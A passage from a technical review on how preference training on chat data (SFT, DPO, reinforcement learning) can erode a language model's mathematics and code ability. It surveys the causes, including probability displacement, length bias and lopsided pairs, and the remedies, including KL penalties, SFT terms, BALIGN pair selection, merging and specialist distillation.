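| SFT on mathematics | 65.8 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 79.4 |

After SFT on chat data, the model solved 127 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems. Its Arena-Hard score also fell by half, so the loss in mathematics didn't bring better conversation. Code scores rose, probably because the base model had struggled to format its replies, which a model can learn to do even from poor chat examples.

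Formatting errors may also explain some of the loss in mathematics. The model trained on mathematics scored 10.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would get 25 percent, so many of its replies probably had no readable answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues didn't sort the errors of the two SFT models as they did for the other models. Their SFT and reinforcement-learning runs also used different prompts and numbers of passes, so the comparison changes more than the training method.

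The result is best read as a warning about training a model on answers it didn't write, not about synthetic data in general. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar fall when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Gemini's responses. But such answers don't always do harm. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, further SFT on the highest-scoring of five answers to each prompt raised GSM8K from 76.8 to 78.7 percent with Open Assistant prompts and to 79.5 percent with UltraFeedback prompts. That model had already been trained on a broad mix of SFT data.

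### How DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO compares how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from the reference model's, so it can succeed without making the preferred answer more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, which leaves 0.70 for everything else it might write. After training, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.01 and 0.84:

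- The log-ratio for the preferred answer is ln(0.15 ÷ 0.20) = −0.29.
- The log-ratio for the rejected answer is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.10) = −2.30.
- With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−0.29 + 2.30) = 0.20, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

The model is now less likely to write the preferred answer. The missing 0.14 of probability has moved to answers that nobody compared, which may be better or worse than either of these two.

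*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces this to the shape of the logarithm. In the example, lowering the rejected answer's probability by 0.09 changes its log-probability by 2.30, while raising the preferred answer's probability by 0.09 would change its log-probability by only 0.37. It is therefore easier to lower the loss by suppressing the rejected answer. If the two answers share much of their wording, this also tends to make the preferred answer less likely.

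Preference training often makes the preferred answers less likely. In one experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), nearly all of the preferred answers became less likely between the first and second passes through the data. With the paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO, about 11 percent did.

However, whether the preferred answer's probability falls or holds steady doesn't prove whether mathematics will suffer. In Yuan's experiment, the score on the sorting task fell 30 points even though the added SFT term kept the preferred answers' probabilities almost exactly where they started. More than 96 percent of the final margin came from suppressing the rejected answers, whose tokens became, on average, about a million times less likely.

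### Length and style

If one answer in a pair is much longer, DPO can increase the margin without learning which is better. Kim and colleagues split the margin (before multiplying by β) into two parts:

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Here r̄_w and r̄_l are the average log-ratios per token for the preferred and rejected answers, r̄ is the mean of the two, Δℓ is the difference in length, and ℓ̄ is the average length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The second part is then zero and the first is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the training has rewarded only the difference in length.

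A preference for short or long answers learned this way can carry over to mathematics. A model that learns to be brief may skip steps it needs to get the arithmetic right, and one that learns to elaborate may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. In SCOPE, removing the length penalty made answers longer and hidden reasoning shorter.

Chat training can lengthen a model's chat answers without making its mathematics solutions much longer. After chat training with a reward model, Yin, Fu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 434 to 440 for the models trained with a verifier. On MATH500, all of their reinforcement-learning runs stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466. The chat-trained model's mathematics may have held up partly because its solutions didn't get much longer.

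Yuan's results suggest a related problem with style. Most of the training pairs favored long, detailed prose, and performance suffered most on the task that required only a label. Because there were only three tasks, Yuan treats this as a pattern rather than an established cause.

### Pairs that are too hard, or too easy

Gao and colleagues trained models on half of a preference dataset and used their loss on each pair in the other half as a measure of its difficulty. Including the difficult pairs in training lowered win rates in open-ended tests. Mislabeling didn't seem to explain this, since reversing the labels on the hardest 40 percent didn't help. The best share of the data to use, starting from the easiest pairs, rose with model size, from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one.

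Those results concern chat quality, and the pattern for mathematics seems to be different. Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the starting model already favored one answer in each pair, using the difference in average log-probability per token. They divided the helpfulness and harmlessness data into five equal groups by this measure and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group separately. The average over five general benchmarks fell by 0.08 points after training on the most balanced pairs and by 3.48 points after training on the most lopsided ones.

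Their explanation covers both kinds of lopsided pair. If the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, training has to overturn something it has learned thoroughly. If the model already strongly prefers the right answer, it has little to learn from the pair, but training still changes its weights. In their data, these easy pairs carried the greater risk.

### Sampling from the current model

A model trained on its own latest answers never has to imitate text it would be unlikely to produce. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training methods on science questions. Two, including GRPO, used new answers from the current model, while SFT and SimPO used fixed data. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained on new answers had moved much less from the base model, measured by KL divergence, and had forgotten less. SimPO learns from rejected answers and one of the two better methods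 doesn't, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than whether training includes bad examples.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to the data, not to the KL penalty usual in reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but SFT on answers the model generated anew for each epoch reduced it substantially. This matters for methods such as POP, which sample all their answers before training. But POP trains with DPO for only one short round, so the model has little time to drift from its own data.

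Writing and scoring new answers throughout training takes computing time, but a small share of such answers may be enough to help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, replacing 10 percent of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2 percent. Replacing 20 percent instead raised it to 81.9 percent. When the preferred answers were of low quality, the gain from the first 10 percent was only 0.7 points.

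Training on answers sampled from the current model does not always prevent damage. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO sampled this way throughout, and chat training still lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH500 score by 12 points. If the reward favors the wrong qualities for long enough, many small steps can take a model far from its starting point.

### A stronger KL penalty

Kim and colleagues tried five strengths of DPO's KL penalty, with β from 0.01 to 0.5. Higher values tended to preserve more general ability but produced smaller gains in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. The usual value of 0.1 balanced the two well. The penalty also requires keeping a second copy of the model to supply the reference probabilities.

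A KL penalty isn't always necessary. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a model on chat without one, and it improved in mathematics and code. PPO's clipping and training on the model's own fresh answers may have limited the drift, and a base model also has less skill to lose. Tracking the KL divergence is still useful because, according to *RL's Razor*, its value on the new task predicts how much a model has forgotten. A developer could therefore get an early warning without running a mathematics benchmark at every checkpoint.

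### Adding an SFT term

An added SFT term rewards the model directly for keeping the preferred answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Yuan set λ to 0.5. The term takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes the probability of the preferred answer. In Yuan's experiment, the preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, which was the term's purpose. But Yuan did no run without the term, so the experiment doesn't show whether it reduced the damage.

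The term protects only the text in the preference pairs. If that text is a long analysis of a company filing, the loss does nothing to protect algebra. OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT was broader because the additional text came from GPT-3's general training data. A developer worried about mathematics could add worked solutions in the same way, preferably correct ones written by the model itself, because SFT on solutions from other sources hurt Qwen3-4B-Base.

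### Choosing the preference pairs

Kim and colleagues used their analysis to design a selection method, BALIGN. It gives each pair a risk score that rises if the starting model strongly favors one answer, the two answers differ greatly in length, or the text resembles general benchmark data. The third criterion is meant to improve preference learning, since the model learned less about preferences from pairs that resembled the benchmarks. BALIGN keeps the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores. The table compares GSM8K scores after training on different selections, including the 5 percent of pairs that Gao and colleagues' method ranks as easiest.

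| Model and training data | All pairs | Random 5% | Easiest 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 76.3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 76.6 | 82.8 | 77.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 83.9 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 80.7 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 83.9 |

Much of the benefit came from training less. Training on a random 5 percent of the helpfulness data took about 50 updates instead of about 1,000, and reduced Llama's loss from 8.6 points to 1.7. Selecting pairs with BALIGN rather than at random added another 0.7 to 2.4 points in the four comparisons. If 10 percent of answers change between right and wrong, all four BALIGN models would pass a non-inferiority test on GSM8K with a two-point margin. On HumanEval, they solved between three fewer and two more problems than the starting model.

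In every comparison, choosing the easiest pairs was worse for mathematics than choosing pairs at random, although it produced some of the largest gains in preference accuracy. This fits the finding that pairs the model already ranks correctly can do harm. Gao and colleagues recommend using much more than 5 percent of the data, so these results don't show how their method performs at its intended setting.

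BALIGN requires running the starting model over the data at most once, while Gao and colleagues' method requires training six extra models. But BALIGN needs samples of the general skills to be protected, and its settings differed between Llama and Qwen. Preference accuracy was slightly higher than with the full data in all four cases, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the answers the model writes.

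Kim and colleagues tested only human preference data. Self-generated pairs may have an advantage, because both answers come from the same model and so probably have similar average log-probabilities. POP also discards pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words, which removes much of the risk from length differences. Both features may help explain why POP's instruction-tuned models kept their mathematics scores.

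### Mixing in tasks with checkable answers

The most direct protection is to keep training on mathematics and code. When Lanchantin and colleagues added mathematics problems to the chat prompts, the 12-point loss on MATH500 became a 10-point gain, although similar mixtures lowered chat quality in two other studies. The method requires suitable problems and a reliable checker, and it leaves less training time for chat.

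A verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores can be many times larger, so when training with both, Yin, Fu and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them to a similar scale. They still gave each prompt only one kind of reward, as *DeepSeek-R1* did, which avoids the noisy results that *Tulu 3* got from adding the two together.

Training on a wider range of verifiable questions may preserve more of a model's chat quality. Yin, Fu and colleagues gave a chat-trained model a second stage of training on mathematics with a verifier, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell nine points. When that stage used multi-domain questions instead, the score fell less than one point, to 60.4 percent, and the model scored 79.6 on MATH500 and 85.4 on HumanEval. These are single runs, but they suggest that questions from many domains are less likely to narrow the way a model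 writes.

### Merging models

Model merging averages the weights of a model before and after preference training:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}}$$

Setting α to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values in between may recover lost skills while keeping part of the new behavior. Averaging requires no further training, so its main drawbacks are the need to evaluate several values of α and any loss of the improvement from training. Early research on merging and the alignment tax used tests of common sense, reading comprehension and translation, which are weak evidence of whether an averaged model can still write a working program. A developer would have to check both mathematics and code at each value, because the best α for one may not suit the other.

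### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

Developers can also avoid combining rewards by training a separate specialist model for each domain, with a reward suited to it, and then distilling the specialists into one student model. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) calls this the standard recipe for merging specialists trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, the student starts from a general SFT model and learns from seven specialists. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and a program sends the answer to the specialist for that domain. The specialist only supplies the probability it assigns to each token in that answer. This stage uses neither the checker's rewards nor a KL penalty toward a reference model.

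*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) uses four specialists and gives the signal for each token as:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ +0.69, and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the signal is −0.69, and the token becomes less likely. Every token gets its own signal, whereas a checker scores only the whole answer. The student also trains on its own text, so this form of distillation avoids the main problem with SFT on another model's answers.

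The recipe takes a lot of compute because developers must train every specialist and then run each one during distillation. The student may also fall short of its teachers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tested this kind of distillation with a single teacher on tasks graded by rubrics. Even when the teacher could see the rubric, the student leveled off well below the teacher, and on all three benchmarks it scored lower than a model trained directly on the rubric's scores. The student did better than a model trained with SFT, scoring 0.618 against 0.555 on one benchmark of research questions. The paper therefore uses distillation as a first stage before reinforcement learning.

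A specialist teacher can also be wrong about what it is supposed to teach. *Who Teaches Which Token?* checks whether the teacher meets each criterion in a rubric before using it to train the student on that criterion. In one example, a student that learned from its specialist on every token got the answer wrong, while a student trained with the check met every criterion.
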